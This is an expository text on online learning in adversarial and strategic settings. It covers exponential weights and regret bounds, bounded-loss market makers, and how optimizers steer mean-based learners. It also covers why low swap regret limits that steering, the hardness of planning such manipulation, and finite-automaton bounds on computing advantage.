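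An obvious way to learn is to follow the leader, choosing whichever action has the best record so far. Suppose that in each round of the hard-bit bet the counterparty submits a sealed order to buy or sell one share at 0.5. The agent accepts or declines, and then both the order and the digit become public. An agent that follows the leader accepts whenever accepting every earlier order would have at least broken even.

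A counterparty that can run the agent's program can predict when the agent will accept an order. In the first round, the agent accepts an order that loses it 0.5. Trading now has a worse record than declining, so the agent declines in the second round, when the counterparty submits an order that would have gained the agent 0.5. This brings trading's record back to zero, so the agent accepts in the third round and loses again. If the pattern repeats for 10,000 rounds, the agent loses 2,500. The counterparty loses nothing on the orders that favor the agent, because the agent never accepts them.

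Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that an opponent that can predict any deterministic learner's choices can force it to have regret of at least 1/2 per round, however long the game lasts. In each round, the opponent gives the action the learner will choose a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, so the learner earns nothing. Over n rounds, at least one action goes unchosen in half of the rounds or more, so playing it every time would have earned at least n/2. The learner has to randomize to avoid this.

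### Exponential weights

Exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, is a standard randomized method that dates from the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε)^(u/h), where u is what that action paid or would have paid.

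The number ε is the learning rate. A small ε makes the agent slow to learn, while a large one makes it overreact to a few rounds. With ε = √((ln k)/n), the agent's expected regret is at most

2h √((ln k)/n) per round

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at k. If the agent's expected payoff in a round is g, the sum grows by a factor of at most 1 + εg/h, which is no more than e^(εg/h). If its expected payoffs add up to G, the sum therefore ends at no more than k·e^(εG/h). But the sum is at least as large as the weight of the best action, which is (1 + ε)^(OPT/h), where OPT is that action's total payoff. Taking logarithms and simplifying gives

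G ≥ (1 − ε) OPT − (h/ε) ln k

Since OPT is at most hn, the agent falls short of it by at most εhn + (h/ε) ln k. The chosen ε makes these two terms equal, so the shortfall over the whole game is at most 2h√(n ln k).

This argument holds however the counterparty chooses the payoffs, provided it fixes each round's payoffs without knowing the agent's random draw for that round. It may know the algorithm, the current weights and every past choice, and it may be able to factor any number. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, state that the adversaries in this literature have unlimited computing power. If the agent generates its random draws with a program, a powerful enough counterparty might predict them.

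The agent also needs fresh randomness in each round. Hartline describes a similar method that gives each action a random head start and then picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, including the head start. If the agent draws the head starts only once, the proof covers only payoffs that were fixed in advance. An opponent that worked out the head starts from the agent's early choices could predict its later choices. Drawing new head starts in every round restores the guarantee.

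The formula for ε requires the agent to know n. An agent that doesn't know how long the game will last can restart the algorithm for periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, which modestly increases its regret.

### Declining the hard-bit bet

In the hard-bit bet with sealed orders, the agent has two actions. Accepting pays 0.5 or −0.5 and declining pays 0, so the payoff range is 1. With h = 1, k = 2 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.0167 per round, so the agent's expected total loss is at most about 167, compared with 5,000 for an agent that always trades.

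Against a counterparty that factors every number and always wins, the agent's expected total loss is about 84, below the bound of 167. The agent starts by accepting half of the orders, but by round 1,000 accepts only about 1.6% of them. The bound also covers counterparties that lose on purpose to lure the agent back. Luring is risky for the counterparty because any order that improves trading's record would have paid the agent if it had accepted.

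These figures are expected losses, and bad luck can add to them. The chance that luck adds more than about 76 over 10,000 rounds is under 1%, by a standard inequality for sums of random payoffs.

Exponential weights keeps most of the gains available from weaker counterparties, which an agent that refuses every bet gives up. If always trading earns an average of 0.1 per round against a counterparty, it earns 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, and exponential weights earns at least 833 in expectation. The agent doesn't have to know in advance which kind of counterparty it faces.

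The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only the orders it accepts, which researchers call bandit feedback. The agent then has to keep accepting some orders to find out whether trading has become profitable. Hartline cites a 2002 bound by Auer and colleagues of 2.63h√((k ln k)/n) per round, which comes to a total of about 310 over 10,000 rounds.

Adding actions raises the regret bound slowly, because the bound depends on k only through its logarithm. If an agent chose among 1,000 trading strategies, including one that declines everything, and saw what each would have earned, its bound would be about 526 instead of 167.

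### Zero-sum games

The regret bound also gives a guarantee for any repeated two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game, v, is the highest average payoff the agent can secure with a randomized strategy, whatever the opponent does. After n rounds, the opponent has made each of its moves in some fraction of the rounds, and these fractions form a randomized strategy. By the minimax theorem, at least one of the agent's actions earns v or more on average against any such strategy. The best fixed action in hindsight therefore averaged at least v, so

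agent's average payoff ≥ v − regret per round

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0 and h is 2. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights loses at most about 0.042 per round in expectation, even to an opponent that knows the algorithm and can compute anything. Choosing uniformly at random would break even on average against any opponent, including one that always played rock, whereas exponential weights would win at least 0.958 per round on average from that opponent. Exponential weights also doesn't need to know the game's rules, only the payoffs of the agent's own actions.

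The guarantee is much less useful in games with very many strategies. A complete strategy for chess specifies a reply to every possible position, so no agent could keep a weight for every strategy. An agent that keeps weights for a short list of chess programs can do about as well as the best program on the list, but that program may still lose every game to a stronger opponent.

In games that are not zero-sum, the same argument guarantees the agent what it could secure against an opponent that only wanted to hurt it, which may be much less than it could get by bargaining well.

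### A market maker with a fixed maximum loss

A market maker can limit its losses without declining any trades, by raising its price as traders buy. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule does this with a cost function. If traders hold q_i shares of outcome i, the function is

C(q) = b ln Σ_i e^(q_i/b)

A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). Before anyone trades, C is b ln N, where N is the number of outcomes. If outcome i happens, the market maker owes q_i and has collected C(q) − b ln N. Since C(q) is never less than q_i, the market maker can't lose more than b ln N, however many shares it sells.

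With b = 100 and two outcomes, the limit is 69.3. A trader who knows which outcome will happen pays 62.0 for the first 100 shares, making a profit of 38.0 and raising the price from 0.5 to 0.73. Another 200 shares bring the total profit to 64.5 and the price to 0.95. After 1,000 shares the profit is 69.3, and buying more would add almost nothing. An agent that kept selling at 0.5 would have lost 500 on the same 1,000 shares.

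A smaller b lowers the limit on the market maker's loss but makes each trade move the price more. With b = 100, buying one share moves the price from 0.5 to 0.5025. With b = 10, it moves the price to 0.525, and the market maker can lose at most 6.93. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) prove in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* that, for a broad class of market makers, the worst-case loss has to be larger the more slowly prices respond to trades.

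Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan also prove that a market maker whose prices cannot approach every possible outcome can lose without limit. If it never lets a price rise above 0.95, for example, a trader who knows that the event will happen can buy unlimited shares and gain at least 0.05 on each. Capping prices to guard against overconfidence therefore removes the guarantee of bounded loss. Incoherence does not remove the guarantee if the prices start out coherent, because the traders who later move them apart pay for any sure profits that others make.

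*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) states the general form of the loss bound. The bound covers every outcome and every sequence of trades, however long, so it holds against traders with any amount of information or computing power.

The loss limit applies to each market separately, and an example from Kroer and colleagues implies that the limits of markets run side by side add up. An agent that opened a new market with b = 100 for each of 10,000 hard bits could lose 69.3 on each, about 693,000 in total. The market maker learns nothing from one market that would protect it in the next. An agent could use exponential weights to decide whether to open each new market, if it capped its possible gain and loss in each one.

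### From a market maker's loss to regret

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows how to turn a market maker with bounded loss into a learning algorithm with low regret. The agent imagines a market in which each of its k actions is an outcome. When an action incurs a loss, the agent simulates traders selling the market maker δ shares in that action per unit of loss. The action's price falls, and the agent uses the new prices as its probabilities of choosing each action in the next round.

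Suppose the market maker can lose at most B, and φ limits how fast its prices respond to trades. When losses per round lie between 0 and 1, the agent's total regret over n rounds is at most

B/δ + δφn/2

With the best choice of δ, this bound is √(2Bφn). For the logarithmic rule, B = b ln k and φ = 2/b, so b cancels and the bound becomes 2√(n ln k). Exponential weights has the same bound, and its probabilities follow the same formula as the imaginary prices.

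*Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (2013), by the same three researchers who had earlier proved the trade-off between price response and loss, matches market making and learning term by term. One important difference is that a market maker's price rises during a trade, so a large buyer pays more than the starting price, whereas a learner has to commit to its probabilities before each round. This adds a little to the learner's regret in every round, so its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the limit on the market maker's loss stays fixed. For the hard-bit bet with sealed orders, the regret bound rises from 167 for 10,000 rounds to 1,665 for a million.

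### Opponents that react

Regret compares the agent's actions with a fixed action on the same sequence of payoffs. This assumes the opponent would have behaved the same way whatever the agent did, which is false for an opponent that reacts to the agent.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. It has no regret, because defecting was the better reply to each move the opponent actually made. If it had always cooperated, it would have received 3 every round.

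Arora and colleagues propose policy regret as a better measure. It compares what the agent received with what the agent would have received by playing one fixed action throughout, given how the opponent would have reacted to that action. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has a policy regret of almost 2 per round.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that sets all later losses according to the agent's first move. If the agent starts with a particular action, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. An agent that chooses its first move by coin toss between two actions expects to lose about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero because both actions carry the same loss in every round.

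An agent can achieve low policy regret if its opponent reacts only to the last m rounds. The agent holds each action for a batch of more than m rounds, then treats the average result as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent behaves as if the agent had always played that action. This slows learning. With bandit feedback, two actions, 10,000 rounds and an opponent that remembers one round, the batches last about 10 rounds, and the main term of the policy regret bound is about 1,980. The corresponding bound on ordinary regret is about 310.

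Ordinary regret still seems meaningful against an opponent that adapts when one of the agent's actions is to decline, although *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says it has no natural interpretation against such an opponent. Declining gives a payoff of 0 however the counterparty would have reacted, so the limit of 167 holds against counterparties that adapt. The zero-sum guarantee also holds, because it compares the agent's payoff with the value of the game, which does not depend on the opponent's reactions. But low regret does not protect the agent from missing out on cooperation, or from an opponent that plans its moves to steer what the agent learns.

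### Limited memory

Exponential weights keeps a running total for each of its k actions. An agent with less memory than that can still achieve low regret, but the memory it needs depends on what the opponent can observe.

If the payoffs are fixed in advance, an agent needs very little memory to keep its regret low. The algorithm in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) keeps a small pool of actions and runs exponential weights on it. It regularly adds random actions, and drops an action if an older one in the pool has done about as well since the newer one joined. This works even though the agent can't tell which action is best overall, which would take memory proportional to the number of actions, k. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) improved the method, reducing total regret over n rounds to about √(kn/S) for a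 memory of size S, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is close to the best possible, and it means that cutting the memory to a hundredth multiplies regret by about ten.

An opponent that watches the agent's past choices can target the actions it has recently used. Peng and Rubinstein prove that the agent then needs memory of roughly √k, where k is the number of actions, for its regret per round to vanish, and that this much is enough. For a million actions, that is about 1,000 units of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors. More computation within each round would not reduce this requirement, which holds even if the agent has unlimited memory during a round and is limited only in what it carries over to the next.

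If the opponent also knows the agent's current probabilities, the agent needs memory proportional to k. To prove that a small memory fails, Peng and Zhang construct a large family of games whose best strategies are far apart. An agent with little memory has few possible internal states, and in most of the games it plays badly in all of them. By the zero-sum guarantee, an agent with vanishing regret would earn close to the value of every game, so its memory cannot be that small.

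*Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* (2026) shows that an agent can also keep regret low with limited memory under bandit feedback, where it sees only the payoff of the action it chose. In the hard-bit bet, the agent needs only two running totals, one for trading and one for declining. Memory becomes a constraint when the agent tries to do nearly as well as the best of many strategies, but it can reduce the memory it needs by keeping its probabilities secret.

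## How an optimizer steers a learning agent

An optimizer is a counterparty that knows an agent's learning rule and plans its moves to steer the agent. Outside zero-sum games, low regret does not protect the agent from an optimizer. Most trade and bargaining is not zero-sum, because a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal. In such a game, an optimizer may earn far more than its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get per round through commitment alone. The excess over that value is the measure of exploitation here.

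Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any low-regret learner without steering it, by playing one fixed strategy throughout. The optimizer adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a learner with vanishing regret can choose those responses in only a vanishing fraction of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

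### Mean-based learners

An optimizer can steer learners that are slow to discount old payoffs. Over T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Exponential weights and its standard version for bandit feedback are both mean-based. Since the totals weight every round equally, an optimizer can build up a lead for one action early and profit while the lead lasts.

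### Training the learner, then harvesting

Deng and colleagues show this with a small game. In each cell below, the optimizer's payoff comes first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands in for a number they let shrink as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. It can't get this by committing to a fixed mix of Top and Bottom. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Top between 50% and about 91% of the time, the learner picks Right, but the optimizer's average payoff is then zero or less. If it plays Top more often than that, the learner picks Left and the optimizer gets zero. The Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer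 can get by committing, is therefore zero.

Now suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner simply follows the leader, the action with the highest total. The optimizer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. Ignoring ties, which affect only a round or two, play goes as follows:

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns | Totals at the end (Left, Mid, Right) |
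|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 500 | 500, −5,000, 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −500 | 0, −4,500, 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | 9,000 | 0 | −4,500, 0, 0 |

During the first half, the optimizer earns nothing but pushes Mid's total down to −5,000. After it switches to Bottom, Mid is the learner's best reply in every round, but Mid's total takes the whole second half to recover. Left has the highest total for the first 500 rounds of the second half, and the learner then plays Right for the remaining 4,500. The optimizer averages 0.9 per round in a game with a Stackelberg value of zero.

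The learner has no regret, because it ends with a total of 0 and no fixed action would have given it more. But it would have earned 4,500 more by playing Mid each time it played Right.

The same schedule also works against exponential weights. When the learner is tuned for 10,000 rounds, the optimizer gets about 6,000 in expectation. This is less than 9,000 mainly because the learner is slow to settle on Left, which beats Right by only 0.1 per round. In longer games, the optimizer's average payoff per round rises toward 0.9.

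### Why low swap regret stops this

A learner's swap regret is the most it could have gained in hindsight by choosing a replacement for each action and making that swap every time it played the action. In the example, swap regret is 4,500, or 0.45 per round. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, the optimizer can earn at most its Stackelberg value per round, plus a term that also goes to zero. Hartline gives a short version of the proof.

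Suppose the learner plays action b in a fraction β_b of the rounds, and let α_b be the mix of moves the optimizer makes in those rounds. Let ρ_b be the extra payoff per round the learner would have earned in those rounds by switching from b to the best single replacement. The swap regret per round, r, is the sum of β_b ρ_b over the learner's actions.

If ρ_b is zero, b is a best response to α_b. An optimizer that committed to α_b could have earned the same amount, so it averaged at most the Stackelberg value V in those rounds. If ρ_b is positive, b is only within ρ_b of a best response. The most an optimizer can earn under this looser condition is the solution to a linear program, and it never exceeds V + Cρ_b, where C is a constant that depends only on the game. Averaging over the learner's actions gives

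optimizer's average payoff ≤ V + C · r

In the example, C is 2. Right is within ρ of a best response only if the optimizer plays Top at least (1 − ρ)/2 of the time, in which case the optimizer can earn at most 2ρ per round. With V = 0 and r = 0.45, the bound is 0.9, which is exactly what the optimizer earned.

A learner with low swap regret escapes the trap because it keeps a separate record for each action it plays. The 5,000 rounds of training count only in the record for Left, so, as Hartline explains, the record for Right is empty when the learner moves from Left to Right. In the first entries of that record, Mid has a payoff of 1 and Right has a payoff of 0, so the learner soon moves to Mid, where the optimizer loses 2 per round.

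If a learner has two actions, low ordinary regret also guarantees low swap regret. The only alternatives to compare with its actual play are always choosing the first action, always choosing the second, and exchanging the two throughout. Ordinary regret bounds the gain from each of the first two, and the gain from exchanging is exactly their sum. An agent that can only accept or decline orders therefore needs only exponential weights.

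### From regret to swap regret

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. Hartline describes it as follows, for a learner with k actions:

1. Run k copies of the low-regret algorithm, one for each action. In each round, every copy recommends a probability for each of the k actions.
2. Find probabilities α with the following property: choosing copy a with probability α_a, and then following its recommendation, produces each action with the probability that α gives it.
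3. Draw an action from α and play it.
4. Give copy a the round's payoffs multiplied by α_a.

Step 2 always has a solution because the recommendations form a Markov chain, and every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution. Using this distribution makes copy a's share of the decisions equal to action a's share of play. Since copy a has low regret, replacing a with any other single action would not have gained much. The total swap regret is at most k times the regret of one copy.

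With well-tuned copies, the bound is 2h√((k ln k)/n) per round, where n is the number of rounds and h is the payoff range. In the example game, the bound is about 0.073, so the optimizer can earn at most about 1,450 over 10,000 rounds, whatever plan it uses. Against exponential weights, it can earn about 6,000 with a simple schedule.

Protecting a learner takes more rounds and computation when it has many actions. With 1,000 actions, the swap regret bound needs ten million rounds to reach the level that the ordinary regret bound for exponential weights reaches in 10,000. The learner also has to store a million weights and solve for 1,000 unknown probabilities in every round. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) describes newer algorithms that, with k actions, reach a swap regret of ε in about (log k)^(1/ε) rounds, ignoring smaller factors. These help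 when k is enormous, but only if the agent can tolerate a fairly large ε. An agent can also achieve low swap regret by best-responding to calibrated forecasts.

### How slowly the protection can arrive

The constant C can be very large, and then a small swap regret permits a large gain. Hartline gives this example, with ε a small positive number:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
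| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero, because Right is the learner's best response whenever the optimizer plays Up with any positive probability. But a learner that plays Left anyway loses only ε, while the optimizer gains 1, so the constant C is 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, a learner with a swap regret of 0.01 per round might be giving the optimizer its maximum payoff in every round.

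Suppose the learner uses exponential weights, tuned for payoffs up to 1 and a game of 10,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Up every time. Right gives the learner only a slightly higher payoff than Left, so the learner still plays Left about 30% of the time at the end. The optimizer earns about 4,000 in total, or 0.4 per round. If the learner is instead tuned for a million rounds, the optimizer's average falls to about 0.08 per round, still well above zero.

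The optimizer doesn't need to plan here, and the learner gives up only about 40 in payoff over the 10,000 rounds. The optimizer's earnings above the Stackelberg value can therefore overstate the harm to the agent. Those earnings matter more if the agent acts for someone who also cares how much the counterparty gains, such as a firm bargaining with a competitor.

### Whether anything weaker would do

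Low swap regret is both sufficient and necessary to keep an optimizer close to its Stackelberg value across all games. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show that for any learning algorithm that incurs a swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, they can construct a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value allows. This game gives the optimizer 2^N moves when the learner has N actions, and a given agent may never meet a game like it. An agent that plays only one known game could be safe with a weaker guarantee.

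Swap regret is harder to define when the agent has private information (Bayesian games) or makes several moves in a row (extensive-form games, such as poker or bargaining). Mansour and colleagues give a game in which the agent runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each thing it could privately know, and the optimizer still averages more than the Stackelberg value per round. Treating each complete strategy as one action is safe but impractical, because 20 yes-or-no decisions already give over a million strategies.

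A learner's swap regret can depend on how its behavior is described. Suppose a buyer privately learns whether an item is worth a lot or a little to it, and accepts half of all offers in either case. It could be mixing "always accept" with "never accept", or "accept only when the value is high" with "accept only when it is low". A rule that replaces "never accept" with something else changes the first mixture but not the second, so the two descriptions can give different swap regret.

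Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, resolve this with profile swap regret. They start from the average over all rounds of the product x_t ⊗ y_t, where x_t is the agent's strategy and y_t the optimizer's. This average determines both players' average payoffs. It can be written in many ways as a mixture of pairs (x_k, y_k) with weights λ_k. Profile swap regret per round is the smallest value, over all such mixtures, of

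Σ_k λ_k [max over x of u(x, y_k) − u(x_k, y_k)]

where u is the agent's payoff. If it is zero, play had the same average payoffs as a mixture in which the agent best responds in every pair. No such pair pays the optimizer more than the Stackelberg value, so the mixture can't either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that vanishing profile swap regret is both necessary and sufficient for resisting manipulation in these games.

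They also give polynomial-time algorithms that limit an optimizer's total excess earnings to a constant times √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game. Computing the profile swap regret of a finished game is NP-hard, so an auditor might have no efficient way to calculate it from the record of play, even though an agent can keep it low.

*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method that controls both profile swap regret and a related measure, linear swap regret. Its bound on linear swap regret grows like d√T, while the bound for the only earlier efficient algorithm grew at least like d⁴√T. In ten dimensions, the new bound is roughly a thousand times smaller, ignoring constants. The method needs a preparatory step that may be slow.

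### Several learners at once

An optimizer that faces two or more learners can't always secure the Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners who each get 1 if they coordinate. They can coordinate in two ways, and the optimizer gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second. If the learners start with the second, neither ever regrets it, so the optimizer keeps getting 0.

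An optimizer can also manipulate a group of learners even when it could not manipulate any member alone. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers whose algorithms set prices on a platform, where the platform's owner is the optimizer. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by varying its play over time. The sellers could avoid this by sharing secret random numbers, which would let them act as a single learner, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and the law may restrict what they share.

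Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the group without shared randomness, but in every round these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no seller can gain by changing strategy alone. There is no known efficient method for doing this in general. They prove that this difficulty is unavoidable, because any efficient algorithms that gave the sellers both low regret and joint protection could also be used to find Nash equilibria efficiently.

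### How hard it is to plan the best steering

The schedule in the first example was easy to find, but the best plan may be harder to find in larger games. Deng and colleagues observe that an optimizer can predict a mean-based learner's next move almost entirely from the learner's running totals. The optimizer therefore has to steer these totals through regions where it profits. Deng and colleagues left open how to solve this problem.

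The first hardness result came in 2024, when Angelos Assos, Yuval Dagan and Constantinos Daskalakis studied learners that use fictitious play, also known as follow the leader. They showed that no polynomial-time optimizer can always come within a certain constant of the best total reward, unless P = NP. This result is limited because the constant is negligible in a long game and fictitious play does not have low regret. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) removed both limitations in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They used a version of the traveling salesman problem to prove that planning against exponential weights, which has low regret, is hard even if the optimizer may fall short of the best reward by a fixed amount per round.

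*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to every deterministic mean-based learner that abandons trailing actions quickly enough, meaning that γT grows more slowly than T raised to a certain exponent below 1. The paper also lets the optimizer randomize in every round, while comparing it only with the best plan that doesn't randomize. Randomizing doesn't make the problem easier here, although it does let an optimizer compute its Stackelberg strategy in polynomial time by linear programming.

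#### The reduction from independent set

An independent set in a graph is a group of vertices no two of which share an edge. Finding a large one is NP-hard, even approximately. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis turn a graph with N vertices into a game in which any profitable plan reveals a large independent set.

The optimizer has one setup move and, for each vertex, a move that activates it and a move that harvests it. The learner has a rewarding action and an alarm for each vertex, an alarm for each edge, and a neutral action whose payoff is always zero. The optimizer earns 1 when it harvests a vertex while the learner plays that vertex's rewarding action, and 0 otherwise.

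A good plan could go like this:

1. The optimizer plays setup for 100N rounds. This lowers the learner's total for every rewarding action to −100 and for every alarm to −150.
2. It activates one vertex for 150 rounds. The total for that vertex's rewarding action rises to 50, while its alarm and the alarms on its edges rise to 0.
3. It harvests the vertex for 50 rounds. The learner mostly plays the rewarding action, whose total falls by 1 per round until it is back at 0. The optimizer earns nearly 50.
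4. It moves to another vertex and repeats steps 2 and 3.

If the new vertex shares an edge with an earlier one, the optimizer has activated both ends of that edge. The edge's alarm rises to 150, above the rewarding action's 50, so the learner plays the alarm and the optimizer earns nothing. This plan therefore earns about 50 for each vertex of an independent set.

An optimizer might try to avoid the alarms by interleaving or randomizing its moves. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis rule this out using only the number of times a plan has activated each vertex. A vertex can yield a substantial reward only if its own activation count has nearly kept up with the setup level and each neighbor's count is at most about half of that. Two neighbors can't both meet this condition at similar setup levels. One can therefore extract an independent set of at least about RN/(6T) vertices from any plan with total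 reward R. An efficient planner that always came close to the best reward would solve the NP-hard problem.

The proof assumes only that the learner rarely plays actions whose cumulative payoff is far below that of the best action, so it covers many algorithms.

#### Zero-sum games

Planning is easy when the game is zero-sum. The optimizer computes the learner's current probabilities and plays the best reply to them, without looking ahead. This strategy earns at least the value of the game in every round, and the learner's regret bound limits how much more any other plan could earn. In rock-paper-scissors against exponential weights over 10,000 rounds, no other plan, even a randomized one, could earn more than about 420 extra points.

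Planning against a learner becomes hard in games only slightly more general than zero-sum games. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) studies games in which the two players' payoffs add up to a product of two numbers, one set by the optimizer's move and one by the learner's. Nash equilibria are easy to compute in these games, but planning against the continuous-time version of exponential weights is NP-hard, even if the optimizer is limited to one fixed mix of moves for the whole game.

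### Whether hardness protects the agent

The difficulty of planning protects bounded agents to some extent in the games that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct. A fixed commitment in these games earns at most 1/(2N) per round, which is close to zero in a large graph. Their bounds also imply that an efficient planner can't guarantee itself even a third of what the best plan earns, unless P = NP.

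But these games are designed to be hard, with exact payoffs that keep the alarms in balance. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise the payoffs could contain before the result fails. The result also requires the number of actions to grow with the length of the game. In a game of fixed size, an optimizer can often find the best plan by brute force. In the first example, the optimizer has only two moves, and exponential weights responds only to how often the optimizer has made each one. Over 10,000 rounds there are about 50 million combinations of counts, so an ordinary computer could work backward through all of them and find the best unrandomized plan exactly.

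Overman solves an even smaller game with a formula. The optimizer earns 1 when it plays its second move and the learner plays its second action. The learner earns 1 when it plays its second action against the optimizer's first move. All other payoffs are zero. Playing the first move earns the optimizer nothing but trains the learner to prefer its second action. After training for a time τ, the optimizer switches and earns

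(T − τ) / (1 + e^(−ητ))

where η is the learning rate. If ηT is 4, the best choice is to train for the first 20% of the game, which earns 0.55T, compared with 0.5T for the best fixed mix. Both are below the Stackelberg value of 1 per round, since a learner with two actions can't be pushed past it, but the planning takes one line of algebra.

The hardness results also concern finding near-optimal plans, but an agent can lose heavily to a plan that is merely good. An optimizer can devise the schedule of 5,000 rounds of Top and 5,000 of Bottom without any search if it knows the payoffs and knows that the learner follows totals. Assos and colleagues note that efficient steering strategies are also known for several common kinds of interaction, including auctions, contracts and persuasion. In repeated auctions, a seller can extract nearly the full value of the goods from a buyer that uses a mean-based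 algorithm.

An agent is therefore safer relying on low swap regret than on the optimizer's inability to plan. Low swap regret caps the optimizer's earnings even if the optimizer has unlimited computing power, so the cap does not depend on P ≠ NP.

### When the optimizer does not know the payoffs

Both the schedules and the hardness results assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. If it doesn't, it has to infer them from the learner's behavior. Slow forgetting then helps the learner, because a mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play and the optimizer can't test a strategy just by trying it once and watching the response. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), the optimizer therefore searches locally, changing its average play a little at a time and observing how the learner adjusts.

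Learners with low swap regret are harder to exploit than mean-based learners, but an optimizer can sometimes learn its Stackelberg strategy faster against them. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a 2023 result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli showing that, in some games, this takes a polynomial number of rounds against learners with low swap regret but exponentially many against mean-based ones.

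*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that a learner can mislead an optimizer by behaving as though it had different payoffs, while still keeping its swap regret low. The learner punishes the optimizer for playing strategies near the Stackelberg one until the optimizer gives them up, even when the optimizer started with correct advice about how to play.

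## How large a computing advantage must be

A counterparty exploits an agent in a zero-sum game if it earns more per round than the value of the game, which is what it would get if both sides played perfectly. A modest computing advantage is often not enough to do this. Game theorists have measured how large the advantage must be by modeling both players as finite automata, which are very simple computers.

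### Players as finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and begins in one of them. Each state specifies a move, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's latest move. The automaton's size is its number of states.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The counterparty wins 1 from the agent if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ, so the value of the game is 0. Suppose the agent uses a two-state automaton that plays heads in state 1, plays tails in state 2, and switches states whenever it loses. A counterparty that knows this can win every round by alternating heads and tails, which requires only two states of its own.

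A counterparty that knows which automaton the agent is using can predict its every move, so the agent has to choose its automaton at random. For example, it could arrange n states in a circle and toss a coin for each one to decide whether that state plays heads or tails. The automaton then repeats the same n moves forever, whatever the counterparty does. A counterparty that remembered the first n moves would win every round after that. But there are 2^n possible sequences, so its own automaton would need about 2^n states to remember which one it saw.

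### The exponential threshold

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that an agent with n states can defend itself in this way unless the counterparty is exponentially larger. Suppose the counterparty has Q(n) states, where Q(n) is at least n, and payoffs are long-run averages. If

ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows,

then the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. Because the condition concerns the logarithm of the larger size, the ratio of the two sizes can grow without limit. A counterparty with n² states, or even n^100, has no advantage left once n is large enough.

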